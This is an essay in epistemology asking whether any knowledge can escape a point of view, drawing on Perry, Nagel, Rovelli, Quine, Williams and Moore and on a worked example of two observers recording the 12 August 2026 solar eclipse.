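# Perspectival objectivity: can any knowledge escape a point of view?

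## What is a point of view, and what would a view from nowhere be?

In philosophy, a point of view, or perspective, is the set of conditions under which someone forms an account of the world: their place and time, what they have access to, what they can grasp and what interests them. Everyone who has described the world has done so from inside it, and so from some perspective. Some philosophers conclude that all knowledge is from a point of view, and a few of them also conclude that facts exist only relative to one. Others think that people can reason their way to descriptions that favour no position, and that physics and mathematics already contain many. The question belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and to the philosophy of science, and the answer affects what anyone can mean by calling knowledge objective.

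A hiker draws a map of a valley while standing in it. She can draw only what she has walked past or seen from a ridge. She marks the trails and the water because she cares about those, and leaves out the rock types that a geologist would have put first. But the map also shows the lake north of the pass, and if that is right, it is right for a pilot overhead and for a reader in another country a century later. Nothing on the map marks where she stood. Two people can agree about everything the hiker did and still disagree about whether her map is a view of the valley from somewhere, because they differ on how much of her situation gets into the map's content.

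### Maps, beliefs and the word "I"

A map is a representation, which means it has content that is true or false. Sentences, beliefs and scientific theories are representations too. A representation's content is distinct from its vehicle, the physical thing that carries it. The vehicle of the hiker's map is a sheet of paper. The map's content includes that the lake lies north of the pass and that the trail forks at the stream, and this content does not share the paper's physical properties, such as its width. The vehicle of a belief is presumably a brain state. Vehicles always have a location and a history, but it is a further question whether content depends on either.

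Some contents plainly depend on a point of view. In *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, the philosopher John Perry (1997) describes indexicals as words whose designation shifts with the speaker, the time or the place. "I" refers to whoever says it, and "here" and "now" refer to the place and time of speaking. "The lake is in front of me" is true when a hiker says it on the shore and false when her friend says it in the car park.

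Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argued that names and dates cannot always replace indexicals such as "I". He described following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so that he could tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, and eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped because of a new belief, which he could only put as "I am making a mess".

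No substitute for "I" explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses the indexical again. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in this chain of stores west of the Mississippi" would likewise explain it only if he believed "I am that philosopher". The description could also be false of him, if he had forgotten that he had shaved that morning and gone to a different shop, while "I am making a mess" would still be true.

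Another of Perry's examples is close to that of the hiker's map. A man who wrote a guidebook to a wilderness is lost there, standing beside a lake the book describes. He knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake but doesn't realise that this is Gilmore Lake. Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could also mark all the same sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are. Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for what is missing in these cases, which are beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is. A map with no "you are here" mark leaves them out, however complete it is otherwise.

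Perry considered whether some facts exist only for one person, so that "I am making a mess", when he says it, expresses a proposition that nobody else can express. He admitted that he could not conclusively refute this idea, but he thought the supermarket case gave no reason to believe it. His own solution distinguishes the state a believer is in from what she believes by being in it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which is why they all look into their carts. Yet each believes something different, since each belief is about a different person. People can also believe the same thing while in different states. Had Perry seen his own reflection and thought "he is making a mess", he would have believed of John Perry exactly what he later came to believe of him, but he would have walked faster. Anyone can believe this fact, though only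 Perry can believe it in the way that makes him stop. On this account, a perspective affects how people hold their beliefs and what they do about them, but the beliefs are still about one common world.

*The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) disputes the link with action. It argues that agents do not generally have to take into account the relation between an indexical and the thing it designates, and that the relations that do matter for action are not generally of that sort. To pick up a cup, for example, one needs its distance and direction, which the rule for using the word "that" does not supply. Perry later explained what he had meant by "essential" in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). The objection concerns what moves people to act, however, and does not seem to affect the campers' case, because they disagree about something that cannot be stated in a guidebook without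 indexicals.

### Nagel on stepping back

The best-known account of how people get beyond their own position comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979) treats objectivity as a method of understanding. In this account, beliefs and knowledge are what is primarily objective, and truths are objective only because people can understand them in this way. To understand something more objectively, a person steps back from her present view of it and forms a new conception that must also explain the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new one may correct or confirm.

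Physics is his main example, and he breaks its development into steps. We first notice that our perceptions are effects that things have on us through our bodies, which are themselves physical. The hiker sees the lake as blue because light from it reaches her eyes. We then notice that the properties that cause our perceptions also have other effects, and can exist without causing any perception. The same light warms a rock, and would warm it if nobody were there. So the light must have a nature that we can separate from how it looks and that need not resemble it. The last step is to form a conception of this nature that is independent of how it appears to us or to any other kind of perceiver. This conception leaves out colours, smells, tastes and sounds. It keeps structure, such as wavelength, which a creature without eyes could understand if it could follow the mathematics.

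Nagel accepts that the evidence comes through human senses, but he argues that the understanding we build on it does not depend on having those senses, so rational creatures to whom everything looked quite different might share our physics. *The View from Nowhere* (1986) gave its name to this kind of understanding, a conception of the world that gives no position in it a special place. It is closely related to what Bernard Williams had called the absolute conception of reality. Whoever has such a conception is always somewhere, but the conception itself does not mark that person's position, just as the hiker's map has no mark on it for the hiker.

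Objectivity in this sense comes in degrees, because a person can step back more than once. *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, by the historian of science Lorraine Daston (1992), quotes the definition in Nagel's 1986 book, by which one view is more objective than another if it depends less on the person's constitution, position in the world and kind of creature. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), Nagel thinks people can detach themselves from their own viewpoint, then from those of their community, their nation and their species. A sketch of the ridge as it looks from the hiker's tent depends on where she pitched the tent. Her map doesn't depend on her location, but it still suits creatures that walk and cannot climb cliffs. A table of elevations depends even less on her point of view.

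This kind of comparison does not require a highest point on the scale, and Nagel does not claim that anyone has reached one. Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, quotes Nagel's description of a hierarchy of conceptions in which the larger ones contain the smaller. People may reach some conceptions larger than their own by making discoveries, but others may stay permanently out of reach.

Murphy (2026) asks how anyone would know whether they had succeeded in the most ambitious step, which is to abstract from the forms of perception and action characteristic of humans. Nagel offers no guarantee, and he warns that people sometimes think they have reached a more objective view when they have merely distorted the subject. The closest thing to a test in his account is that the new conception should make sense of the old one, as the physics of light helps to explain why the lake looks blue. This is a reasonable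 check on a step already taken, but it cannot show that no trace of the human standpoint is left.

Nagel also does not think that the most objective account is always the best one. He holds that reality includes appearances, and that some features of an experience can be understood only by someone who can have or imagine that experience. An objective conception must therefore include an admission that it is incomplete. Williams reviewed the 1986 book in *A Passion for the Beyond* and found Nagel's slogan, that reality is not just objective reality, a little unclear. He had good reason to, because if objectivity is a style of understanding, it is not a way in which some things exist and others do not.

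Nagel raises a broader version of Perry's problem. He imagines a complete description of the world that includes a person called TN, with his whole history and all his experiences, and asks where it contains the fact that "TN is me". In the lectures he answers that each person contains an "objective self", which can form a conception of the centreless world and then locate itself at one point inside it. On this account, the fact is not irreducibly first-personal and has a place in the real world. By 1986, according to the reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he was treating it as a further truth that no impersonal conception can include. The reviewer suspected that the puzzle came from a peculiarity of language. An objective description of the universe would also leave out that this place is here and that this moment is now, and few people find it amazing that "now" is ten past four.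 This view is close to Perry's and simpler than Nagel's later one, since the impersonal description omits a way of believing something but has not been shown to omit a fact.

Leibniz and Kant each worked out a version of these ideas much earlier. In the *Monadology* of 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described a world of simple substances, each representing the entire universe from its own point of view, much as one town looks different from different sides. Daston calls this an isolated case, since other writers of the century used the language of viewpoints only for morals and art. Later in the century, Immanuel Kant argued that we know things only as they appear to us, under conditions such as space, time and causality, and not as they are in themselves. He still gave those conditions "objective validity", because no experience is possible without them. The reviewer of Nagel's book separates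 a milder Kantian worry, that our senses are limited, from a more disturbing one, that our concepts may be. Instruments and brain science may let us correct for the limits of our senses, but if the limit lies in our concepts, we would be in the position of a dog faced with calculus.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The meaning of "objective" has changed over time, as Kant's usage reminds us. Daston points out that medieval philosophers used the word mainly for objects of thought, nearly the reverse of what people mean now. She finds several meanings in current use, each with its own history, and three of them matter here.

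Sometimes "objective" means independent of minds. A mountain has a certain height whether or not anybody measures it. Daston calls this ontological objectivity. The word can also mean that different observers agree, or would agree once they set aside whatever is peculiar to each of them. Daston calls this "aperspectival" objectivity, and she argues that its essence is communicability. It began in eighteenth-century writing on ethics and taste, where David Hume advised the critic to forget his friendships and particular circumstances. It reached the natural sciences only in the mid-nineteenth century, when scientists had to compare results across countries and levels of training. People also call a result objective because an unbiased method produced it. Daston's "mechanical" objectivity, under which scientists must not interpret or beautify what they report, is a strict form of this.

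The three do not always occur together. Everyone in a country may agree that a banknote is worth ten pounds, although its value depends entirely on what people think. A surveyor free of all prejudice can still get a mountain's height wrong because of a faulty instrument. Daston mentions the rare observer who can detect a faintly glowing substance with the naked eye. That ability is as much a personal quirk as slow reactions are, so accepting only what everyone can confirm would exclude a true observation along with the errors.

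In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Heather Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of objectivity, which concern people's interactions with the world, individual reasoning and social procedures. All of them come in degrees, and she argues that none reduces to another. She leaves out independence from all human thought because nobody could check for it without non-human knowers to compare views with. This is a fair point about practice, but it does not show that the idea is empty. Nagel's method relies on the same idea. Daston uses his definition to illustrate aperspectival objectivity, but Nagel's reason for stepping back is his belief that we and our appearances belong to a larger reality. *Scientific Objectivity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats faithfulness to facts as the natural conception to begin from and describes the prospects for a science with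 a view from nowhere as "fairly slim", two judgements that are compatible.

### Origin, content and fact

The claim that "everything is perspectival" is just as ambiguous. It can stand for any of these:

- The origin thesis: every account of the world is produced by an embedded system, that is, a system that is part of the world it represents. The hiker drew her map in the valley, and astronomers compile their catalogues inside the universe they are cataloguing.
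- The content thesis: what every account represents as being so depends on the point of view of its maker. "The lake is in front of me" is an easy case. According to the content thesis, "the lake is north of the pass" is another case, if a less obvious one.
- The fact thesis: there are no facts except relative to a perspective. Speed is the usual model. A sleeping passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track, and there is no further fact about how fast she is really going. The fact thesis extends this to everything.

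Hardly anyone disputes the origin thesis. Nagel insists on it, since the creatures in his account have to recognise that the world contains them, but he thinks it implies nothing specific about how appearances relate to reality. Sedivy doubts this. She suggests that if we are integral parts of the world, understanding how we belong to it might teach us more about ourselves and the world than the mere idea that it contains us.

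Others argue directly from the origin of knowledge to its content. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *There Is No ‘Hard Problem Of Consciousness’*, observes that knowers are part of the world and concludes: "Any account is perspectival because knowledge is always embodied." McGinn, in *Concepts of the Physical World*, argues similarly that because human minds form concepts and human brains realise them, even a physics built from mathematics and logic will not be free of human subjectivity. He still thinks that physics can be true and useful, and even objective in less demanding senses, such as being testable and communicable.

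Covoni and Rovelli (2025) go further in *Tractatus Quanticus*, stating that "all facts are relative facts" and calling the question of whether a perspective-independent reality exists meaningless. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Carlo Rovelli's Radical Perspective on Reality* (2025), Rovelli described the view as very radical because it rules out any plain list of what there is in the world and how it is. A perspective here is what holds relative to a given physical system, whether or not that system has a mind. Covoni and Rovelli compare perspectives to reference systems in relativity and add that a person's knowledge does not create the world.

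Much of the dispute depends on unstated moves between these theses, and each move needs its own premise. Perry's guidebook writer would mark "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks" the same way at home in Berkeley as when lost in the wilderness, so a writer's being somewhere does not by itself make the content of the sentence depend on where. The move from content to fact needs a further premise, because Perry's shopper has fully perspectival beliefs about a mess that is there for everyone. Pointing out that nobody can stand outside the world supports only the origin thesis, not the fact thesis. Conversely, the lake's existence before any hiker saw it is a reason to doubt some versions of the fact thesis, but it leaves open whether every map of the lake is a map from somewhere.

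## Does being part of the world confine all knowledge to a point of view?

Perry's guidebook writer can be lost in the wilderness without his whereabouts getting into the book. Rovelli's reason for calling every account perspectival all the same is a very general one, and it applies to physics textbooks as much as to guidebooks. In his Noema essay, which is mainly about consciousness, Rovelli describes theories as tools that help us find our way around, and as parts of the very world they describe. Covoni and Rovelli draw the conclusion in one sentence: "since any knower is part of reality, all knowledge is necessarily perspectival." This is the embeddedness argument, and in steps it runs:

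1. Every knower is part of the world.
2. Knowledge exists only as a physical state of a knower, or as a physical relation between the knower and something else.
3. So some part of the world produces every account of the world (the origin thesis).
4. So what every account represents as being so depends on the point of view of whoever produced it (the content thesis).

Covoni and Rovelli extend the second step to language. They write that a sentence exists only if someone utters it, and that the utterance is itself an event in the world. Few people who think of humans as natural creatures will object to any step before the last.

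The word "perspectival" can hide how large that last step is. Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, explains that knowledge is perspectival because it is information that one part of nature has about the rest. If the word means only that, the conclusion follows at once, but it just repeats the origin thesis. But Rovelli also claims that "there is no third person view of reality" and that supposedly objective knowledge is as subjective as anything else, and these claims need the content thesis.

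### Rebuilding the boat at sea

The premises have a long history in naturalism, the view that philosophy should treat human beings and their knowledge as part of nature. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, compared people trying to improve their knowledge to a sailor who must rebuild his boat at sea. The sailor has no dry dock, so he can replace a plank only while standing on others.

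The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this image the model for a new theory of knowledge. Earlier philosophers had hoped to derive science from sense experience. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, argued that they had failed in two ways. They could not prove general laws from experience, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. They also could not translate statements about physical things one by one into statements about experience, because usually only a large block of theory has testable consequences. Quine proposed to study instead how people actually get from the evidence to the theory. A psychologist would expose a physical human subject to patterns of light and try to explain how he comes to describe a three-dimensional world with a history.

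The psychologist then realises, as Quine puts it, that "our position in the world is just like his," because she built her own psychology and physics from the same kind of stimulation that she gives her subject. Quine called this reciprocal containment, because the study of knowledge is part of natural science but also has to explain all of natural science. He thought this circularity was harmless once people had stopped trying to deduce science from sense data.

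Quine therefore accepts the first three steps but does not conclude that evidence differs between knowers. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson had argued that it does, because where a physicist sees an X-ray tube, a beginner sees a glass and metal instrument full of wires and screws. Quine replied by defining an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict under the same stimulation. "That is an X-ray tube" passes this test among physicists. If the group includes beginners, the test requires plainer sentences that everybody accepts. Quine calls the result an absolute standard if the community includes all or most speakers of the language. This is enough to answer Hanson, but it is only a standard of agreement, closer to Daston's communicability than to a view from nowhere.

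Rovelli also uses Neurath's boat, and complains that even Quine went on treating knowledge as something unphysical. That complaint is hard to reconcile with Quine's text, where the knower is a physical subject from the start. Both men begin with a knower who is part of the physical world, but they disagree about what follows from that.

### From the vehicle to the content

Anyone who writes "7 is prime" writes it at a particular place and time and for some reason, but the sentence is about the number 7, and none of these circumstances affect its meaning. The origin thesis is true of this sentence, while the content thesis appears to be false of it. The inference from the first thesis to the second is therefore invalid as it stands. Every vehicle, such as a written sentence, has a place in the world, but it doesn't follow that its content has a corresponding feature.

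The Australian philosopher David Stove thought this kind of reasoning was both very bad and very common. Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, describes a competition Stove held in 1985, which gave half the marks for how bad an argument was and half for how widely philosophers endorsed it. Stove gave the prize to his own entry, the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or under our own forms of understanding, so we cannot know them as they are in themselves. He parodied it by arguing that we can eat oysters only under the physiological conditions for eating oysters, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves.

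Franklin also compares the brain to a calculator. When someone types 2 + 2 into a calculator and it displays 4, the wiring explains only part of why. A full explanation must also mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because the engineers chose the wiring to fit arithmetic. Only a wrong answer can be explained by physical causes alone. A brain that does science is also a physical device, and describing how it works does not settle whether its results are true, or whether they are true for everyone or only for some.

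Rovelli's position is milder than the one Stove attacked. Rovelli believes the world is real and knowledge can be highly reliable. Franklin also concedes that Stove's diagnosis leaves a real problem, because perceptual experience depends on what happens inside the head and nobody has a satisfying account of how it gives us knowledge of the world outside. The fallacy is to treat that problem as proof that we never have such knowledge.

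Rovelli's own account of information suggests that a thorough naturalist can keep the distinction between vehicle and content, although a defender of Rovelli could argue for giving it up because content must be physical too. Rovelli imagines two balls, each of which can be in box 1 or box 2, so there are four possible arrangements. If a short chain forces the balls to be in the same box, only two arrangements remain. The information each ball carries about the other is the logarithm of the number of arrangements possible without the chain minus the logarithm of the number possible with it, which is ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2. Someone who finds the first ball in box 1 learns that the second is there too. The first ball is the vehicle of this information, but the information is about the second ball, and a third ball chained to the second could have carried it equally well.

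If an insect riding on the first ball could not read the numbers on the boxes, it would learn only that the other ball is "in here with me". Its information would be perspectival because of what it can detect, not simply because it is inside a box.

### One eclipse, two records

Numbers are an easy case because arithmetic is not about any place, but an astronomical event is harder. On 12 August 2026 the Moon's shadow passed over Greenland and Iceland and crossed the Atlantic to Spain. Macdonald (2025), in *The total solar eclipse of 2026 August 12*, had calculated that the shadow would reach the Spanish north coast at 18:27. Suppose one astronomer watched from Reykjavík and another from a ship off eastern Spain, and each noted the Sun's position at maximum eclipse. They used horizon coordinates, which give the Sun's altitude above the horizon and its azimuth, or compass direction, measured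 clockwise from north.

The figures in solar-eclipse.info's *Reykjavík, Iceland* (2026) put the Sun at an altitude of 24.5° and an azimuth of 252.8° at maximum eclipse in Reykjavík, at 17:48:43. For the ship, Astro Adventures' *Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 August 12* (2024) gives 3.3° and 286.5°, at 18:31:41. Both records can be right, but we can't simply join them. "At maximum eclipse the Sun was 24.5° up and 3.3° up" describes no possible sky, because each altitude is relative to the observer's location.

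To get rid of "here", the astronomers put their positions into the calculation. If φ is the observer's latitude, a the altitude and A the azimuth, the Sun's declination δ, which is its angular distance north of the celestial equator, follows from

sin δ = sin φ sin a + cos φ cos a cos A.

The figures from Reykjavík, at 64.1° north, give a declination of 14.8°. Those from the ship, at 39.9° north, give 14.7°, and the difference could come from rounding. Espenak (2016), in *Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12*, lists the Sun's declination at greatest eclipse as 14°48′ (14.8°). A similar calculation with the time and the longitude gives the Sun's other celestial coordinate, right ascension.

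One can use such positions for the Sun and Moon to work out where the shadow falls. Espenak's *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* lists the latitude and longitude of the shadow's edges and central line every 120 seconds, without reference to any observer. The Sun's altitude and azimuth, also listed along the central line, are facts about those places whether or not anyone is standing there. Anyone who has the Sun's celestial coordinates can also reverse the calculation and recover what each astronomer wrote down.

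Somebody had to choose the table's origin and axes, but a choice of coordinates is a convention, not a point of view. For example, solar-eclipse.info gives the azimuth at Reykjavík as −107.2°, while Orbital Radar's *Reykjavík* gives 253°. These are the same direction, counted opposite ways from north and rounded differently. According to the *SPICE-Based Besselian Element Generator*, an online tool that computes the numbers describing an eclipse shadow, a new reference time changes those numbers but not the underlying geometry.

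The table also reflects human interests. People on the ground care about the narrow strip where the Sun disappears completely, so astronomers tabulate it. They leave out the weather, although cloud cover in Reykjavík averages 76% on that date. These interests explain why the table exists and what it includes, but they don't make an entry true for one reader and not for another.

The use of names such as "Earth" and "Moon" is a more serious candidate. Someone on a distant planet with a similar moon would have to know which planet the table was about. The philosopher A. W. Moore, who defends the possibility of descriptions from no point of view, accepts in *The Metaphysics of Perspective* that nobody can refer to particular things without a point of view. He thinks that general descriptions of kinds of planet and star might still convey the same facts. If he is wrong, the table does retain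 some perspective, but both astronomers share it with everyone else on Earth, and it doesn't depend on either one's position at sea or in Iceland. Being part of the world isn't enough to produce this perspective, since the person who wrote "7 is prime" was just as much a part of the world and named no particular thing in it.

### Partial or perspectival

Covoni and Rovelli write that information is always partial "because it is incomplete and perspectival", as if the two went together, but information often has one of these properties without the other. A list of everything visible from the hiker's tent, with each item described as to the left or to the right, would be perspectival but complete in its way. One line of the eclipse table leaves out nearly everything about 12 August, yet it doesn't depend on anybody's position.

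Joining two accounts with "and" is a useful test of whether they depend on a point of view or are only partial. Moore gives the example of someone who says truly in June, "It is humid", and truly in December, "It is snowing." Saying "It is humid and it is snowing" would not convey what made both remarks true. The speaker first has to add the dates, as the astronomers had to add their latitudes. Accounts that are only partial can be joined unchanged. The hiker's trails and a geologist's rock types can go on one sheet of paper, and both remain true.

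An account can also be mistaken, which is a separate problem. Espenak gives the moment of greatest eclipse as 17:47:05.8 on a uniform time scale and 17:45:53.3 on one that follows the Earth's rotation. The 72.5-second difference is a 2016 estimate of how far the Earth's rotation would lag behind uniform time by 2026. If that estimate was wrong, the second time is wrong for every reader.

### What could close the gap

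The content thesis may be true even if it does not follow from the origin thesis alone. Rovelli and others offer further premises that might connect the two.

One reason to think it does is that a finite system registers only some of what is there. Rovelli observes that physical systems generally interact through a subset of their variables. A thermometer, for example, responds to the heat of a cup of tea and not to its colour. Its reading is partial, but someone with a colour chart can add her own result without converting either one. Entropy is Rovelli's better example. It is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that share the same values of certain large-scale variables, so it depends on which variables count as large-scale. Rovelli proposes counting those through which some given system interacts with the tea. "The entropy of the tea" would then be incomplete, just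 as "in front" is incomplete until we say in front of what. This dependence on a perspective is real and hidden, but the usual remedy works. Once someone names the variables, anyone who calculates the entropy relative to them gets the same value. Rovelli also grants that the cup behaves as it does regardless of us.

Every account also has some level of detail. Covoni and Rovelli offer "The forest has grown" and "New trees are born near the old ones" as two descriptions of the same events, and they hold that descriptions at different levels never contradict each other. If so, people can accept both, and the choice of level only makes each description partial. However, they suggest that different levels may need different logics, which could make the descriptions harder to combine, but they give no example.

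Looking at the wrong level of detail can mislead. Elgin (2010), in *Keeping things in perspective*, recalls the figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley, which suggested discrimination against women across the university but the opposite within each department. Both patterns were real. People erred by using the university-wide figures to answer a question that required the departmental ones, so the example illustrates fallibility.

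A stronger premise is Rovelli's claim that evolution led us to patch together our concepts for everyday purposes, and that a signal's meaning comes from its usefulness to an organism. For example, a bacterium has receptors that respond to a nutrient and make it swim towards food. The link between its internal state and the food counts as meaningful information because it helps the bacterium survive.

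This plausibly explains why creatures have the concepts they have. A need affects a concept's content only where it is part of the concept, as in "edible", which always means edible for some kind of creature. The hiker marks the stream because she gets thirsty, but thirst is not part of the concept of water, so the claim that water flows there is not about her thirst. Colour is harder to classify. Moore counts "Lemons are yellow" as perspectival because a creature with senses incompatible with ours could describe lemons truly in terms that no one can simply add to ours. In the essay, he assumes this more than he argues for it.

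One could insist that having concepts is itself having a point of view. The content thesis would then be true even of "7 is prime", but it would say very little, since nobody supposed that people could think without concepts. Jerry Fodor, reviewing a book of Moore's in the London Review of Books, blamed the whole difficulty on the assumption that speaking a language involves having an outlook, which enters into everything its speakers mean. He wrote that his cat has long whiskers, and that this is not relative to any perspective or conceptual system. To represent this fact, Fodor needed only to be able to represent the cat, the whiskers and the cat's having them.

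The reply is good, but its example is slightly unfortunate. Whiskers are long only by comparison with something, presumably other cats' whiskers, and speakers choose the comparison. "Seven centimetres long" would have been a better example. A perspectivist could also answer that the dispute is about what it takes to represent the whiskers, not about the whiskers themselves.

The last premise is that a representation has content only through the practices of its users. In one sense this is obviously true and doesn't confine knowledge to a point of view. "Tibet is mountainous" means what it does because of how English speakers use the words, but it is still about Tibet. Elgin remarks that "Murble is morbish" would have conveyed the same information if those had been the English words.

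Elgin then gives a more demanding argument, which she finds in the work of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Scientists justify their claims by measurement, and to measure something, a scientist has to work out how it would appear from where she is. For example, a metallurgist testing an alloy must know what metal fatigue looks like on her instruments. This thinking is indexical because it concerns how things look "from here". Elgin concludes that science needs perspectival representations, and that treating its results as free of every point of view separates them from the methods that support them.

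The argument succeeds for testing and for use. The astronomer in Reykjavík cannot check the eclipse table, or even look up at the right moment, unless she believes something like "I am at this latitude and it is now 17:48." But that is one of Perry's locating beliefs, separate from the table itself, and her colleague on the ship uses the same table with a different one. Elgin accepts that scientists can produce non-indexical representations in Cartesian coordinates, and that people can understand them without locating themselves in that space. Her argument shows that science needs some perspectival representations. To conclude that the results are perspectival too, one would have to assume that a claim has the same perspective as the evidence for it, which is very like assuming that content has the same location as its vehicle.

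In a more radical form of the practice premise, a community's ways of using its sentences fix their content so tightly that no outsider can share it, or so loosely that there is no single content to share. Quine held something like the second view. He argued that because most sentences have testable consequences only as parts of a whole theory, two translators could give very different versions of the same sentence that both fit every observation, and nothing would make one of them right. If so, the meaning of a theoretical sentence depends on a scheme of translation. This is the best route to a broad content thesis, although Quine largely exempts observation sentences. But it rests on a disputed theory of meaning, which doesn't depend on speakers having bodies or living inside the universe. It would apply as much to an angel's sentences as to a physicist's, if the angel had learned its language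 from other speakers.

### From perspectival accounts to relative facts

Covoni and Rovelli also hold the fact thesis, but it would not follow from the content thesis even if the content thesis were true without exception. Suppose people could not give dates and had only words like "today" and "yesterday". Every remark about the weather would then be from some point in time. But Tuesday's "It is humid today" and Wednesday's "It was humid yesterday" could still report the same humid day. Moore makes the general point that perhaps people can convey a fact only from some point of view, without having to occupy any particular one.

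The missing premise is that whatever makes a perspectival account true is confined to that perspective. Covoni and Rovelli come closest to arguing for this when they call the idea of an absolute, inaccessible reality useless, on the grounds that it plays no role except to trouble us. But an idea can be useless in research and still be meaningful. They also say that we know reality to be wider than the information we have about it. For this to be consistent with the fact thesis, they must mean that there are perspectives other than one's own, not that anything exists outside all perspectives.

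Physicists concluded that speed is relative because the laws of mechanics work equally well in a smoothly moving ship and in a harbour, so no experiment can show that one of them is truly at rest. They did not infer it from the fact that every physicist is always moving. A good argument that all facts are relative would need a comparable discovery, and Covoni and Rovelli look for one in quantum physics.

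## Could any description be from no point of view?

The embeddedness argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Refuting the content thesis requires a positive reason to think that a description can be from no point of view. Two of the strongest attempts to give one come from the British philosophers Bernard Williams and A. W. Moore. Williams argued that anyone who has the idea of knowledge is committed to a picture of the world that does not depend on any particular perspective. Moore built a more exact argument from the same starting point, about single representations instead of a whole picture.

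### One world behind two accounts

In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), Williams wrote that "knowledge is of what is there anyway". Moore (2009), in *Realism and the Absolute Conception*, treats this remark as the famous expression of Williams's realism. If the hiker knows that the lake is north of the pass, the lake was there before she knew it and would have been there if she had stayed at home.

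*Williams' absolute conception* (2010), a philosophy lecturer's notes on the argument, works through what follows if two people have different beliefs about the world and both are right. The astronomers in Reykjavík and off Spain can serve as the two people. One recorded that the Sun was 24.5° up, the other that it was 3.3° up. If both records are knowledge, both are about the same Sun, and it must be possible to explain how each record relates to it and to the other record. The explanation will mention the Sun, the Earth and both observers. But it is itself a representation, with its own concepts and its own assumptions about the laws of nature. Someone else might have a different representation that is also put forward as knowledge. It must then be possible to conceive of how those two are related, and so on for every representation that might be put forward as knowledge. Williams thought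 that if we could not form this conception, we would have no adequate idea of the reality that all the representations are about. He called it the absolute conception of reality, and concluded that it must be possible if knowledge is possible.

Perhaps any two true accounts fit into a wider one, but the argument's final step, that a single account is wide enough for all of them, does not follow. Every whole number has a larger one, yet there is no largest whole number. Similarly, Nagel's hierarchy of ever larger conceptions need not include a largest one.

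The lecturer doubts the beginning of Williams's argument. Someone who understands the true sentence "Sootica is in her basket" already grasps what must be the case for it to be true, namely that Sootica is in her basket. It is unclear why she would have to fit the sentence into a wider account before she could think of the cat as being there anyway. This objection seems correct for simple beliefs. Williams's argument is more persuasive for cases like that of the astronomers, where two true accounts look incompatible and repeating them does not explain how both can be right.

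Williams himself pointed out a dilemma about what the absolute conception contains. If we specify it only as whatever all these representations represent, it is empty, and we cannot use it to compare one representation with another. We might instead fill it in with a definite picture of the world, such as one of particles and fields. But that picture is just one of our many representations, and we have no independent position from which to rank it above the others.

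### A picture that explains the others

Williams's solution was to specify the picture as the one a finished science would give. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher and the idea's best-known critic, identifies three features of this picture in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (1992).

A description from no point of view would use only primary qualities. Descartes counted extension as one of these, and modern physics adds others such as mass and charge. Green and heat are secondary qualities. Williams asked his readers to imagine the world before it contained any observers. According to him, calling the grass green or the day hot in that world describes only how the grass would have looked or the day would have felt to creatures with bodies like ours. A description of that world in primary qualities can leave this out.

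Different investigators, even ones very unlike us, could also converge on this picture, and the best explanation of their agreement would be that this is how things are. Agreement for some other reason does not count. According to Moore (2003) in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, Williams accepted that an ethical judgement, such as an accusation of infidelity, can be straightforwardly true. But he thought that if people come to agree in ethics, a reflective explanation of their agreement will come from history or anthropology, whereas in science there is some hope that people accept a judgement because it is true.

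Finally, the picture includes a theory of error, which explains how people come to have partial or mistaken views, and how they could arrive at the picture itself. In Putnam's illustration, Elmer is at the top of a hill and Ermintrude is at the bottom, and each looks tiny to the other. Anyone who knows their sizes, their positions and the laws of optics can work out how each looks to the other. Williams hoped that something like a perfected physics would let us do the same for every perspective.

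If it could, it would avoid both sides of the dilemma. The picture would not be empty, because we have some idea of what an adequate physics would look like, and it would not be merely ours, because others could reach it too and it would account for its rivals. According to the lecturer's notes, the philosopher John McDowell objects that much the same dilemma arises about the word "science". If science is whatever gives us access to reality, the word adds nothing. If it is a method that people have practised in certain laboratories in certain centuries, it is local, and we need a reason to think it leads beyond our own perspective. The theory of error was supposed to supply that reason, but it can do so only if physics could include such a theory.

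Anderson finds a different objection in Nietzsche. Williams believed that people have a reason to do something only if the reason is grounded in one of their own motivations, such as a desire or a commitment. On Anderson's reading, Nietzsche thought the same about reasons for belief, so even theoretical reasons are "internal" and therefore perspectival. This would make convergence harder to explain, since investigators with different motivations might have no common reason to accept the same theory. But two people who accept an eclipse table for different reasons can still read the same predictions in it.

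### Moore's test

Moore's *Points of View* (1997) starts with individual representations rather than a whole picture of the world, and considers whether any could be absolute. Moore defines a representation as absolute if its content can be combined with that of any other possible representation "by simple addition".

If Ann says "I am English" and Karl says "I am German", both may be right. But nobody can combine what they said by saying "I am English and I am German". Someone first has to replace the "I", perhaps by saying "Ann is English and Karl is German". This is why the original remarks are perspectival. By contrast, Ann and Karl can each add "7 is prime" to what they already hold without adjusting it for who said it first.

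The words "any other possible" make this test hard to pass. "Lemons are yellow" combines easily with both Ann's remark and Karl's, but Moore counts it as perspectival because creatures with different senses might truly say something that does not combine with it in this way. A representation is perspectival if it fails even once, so no number of successes can prove that it is absolute.

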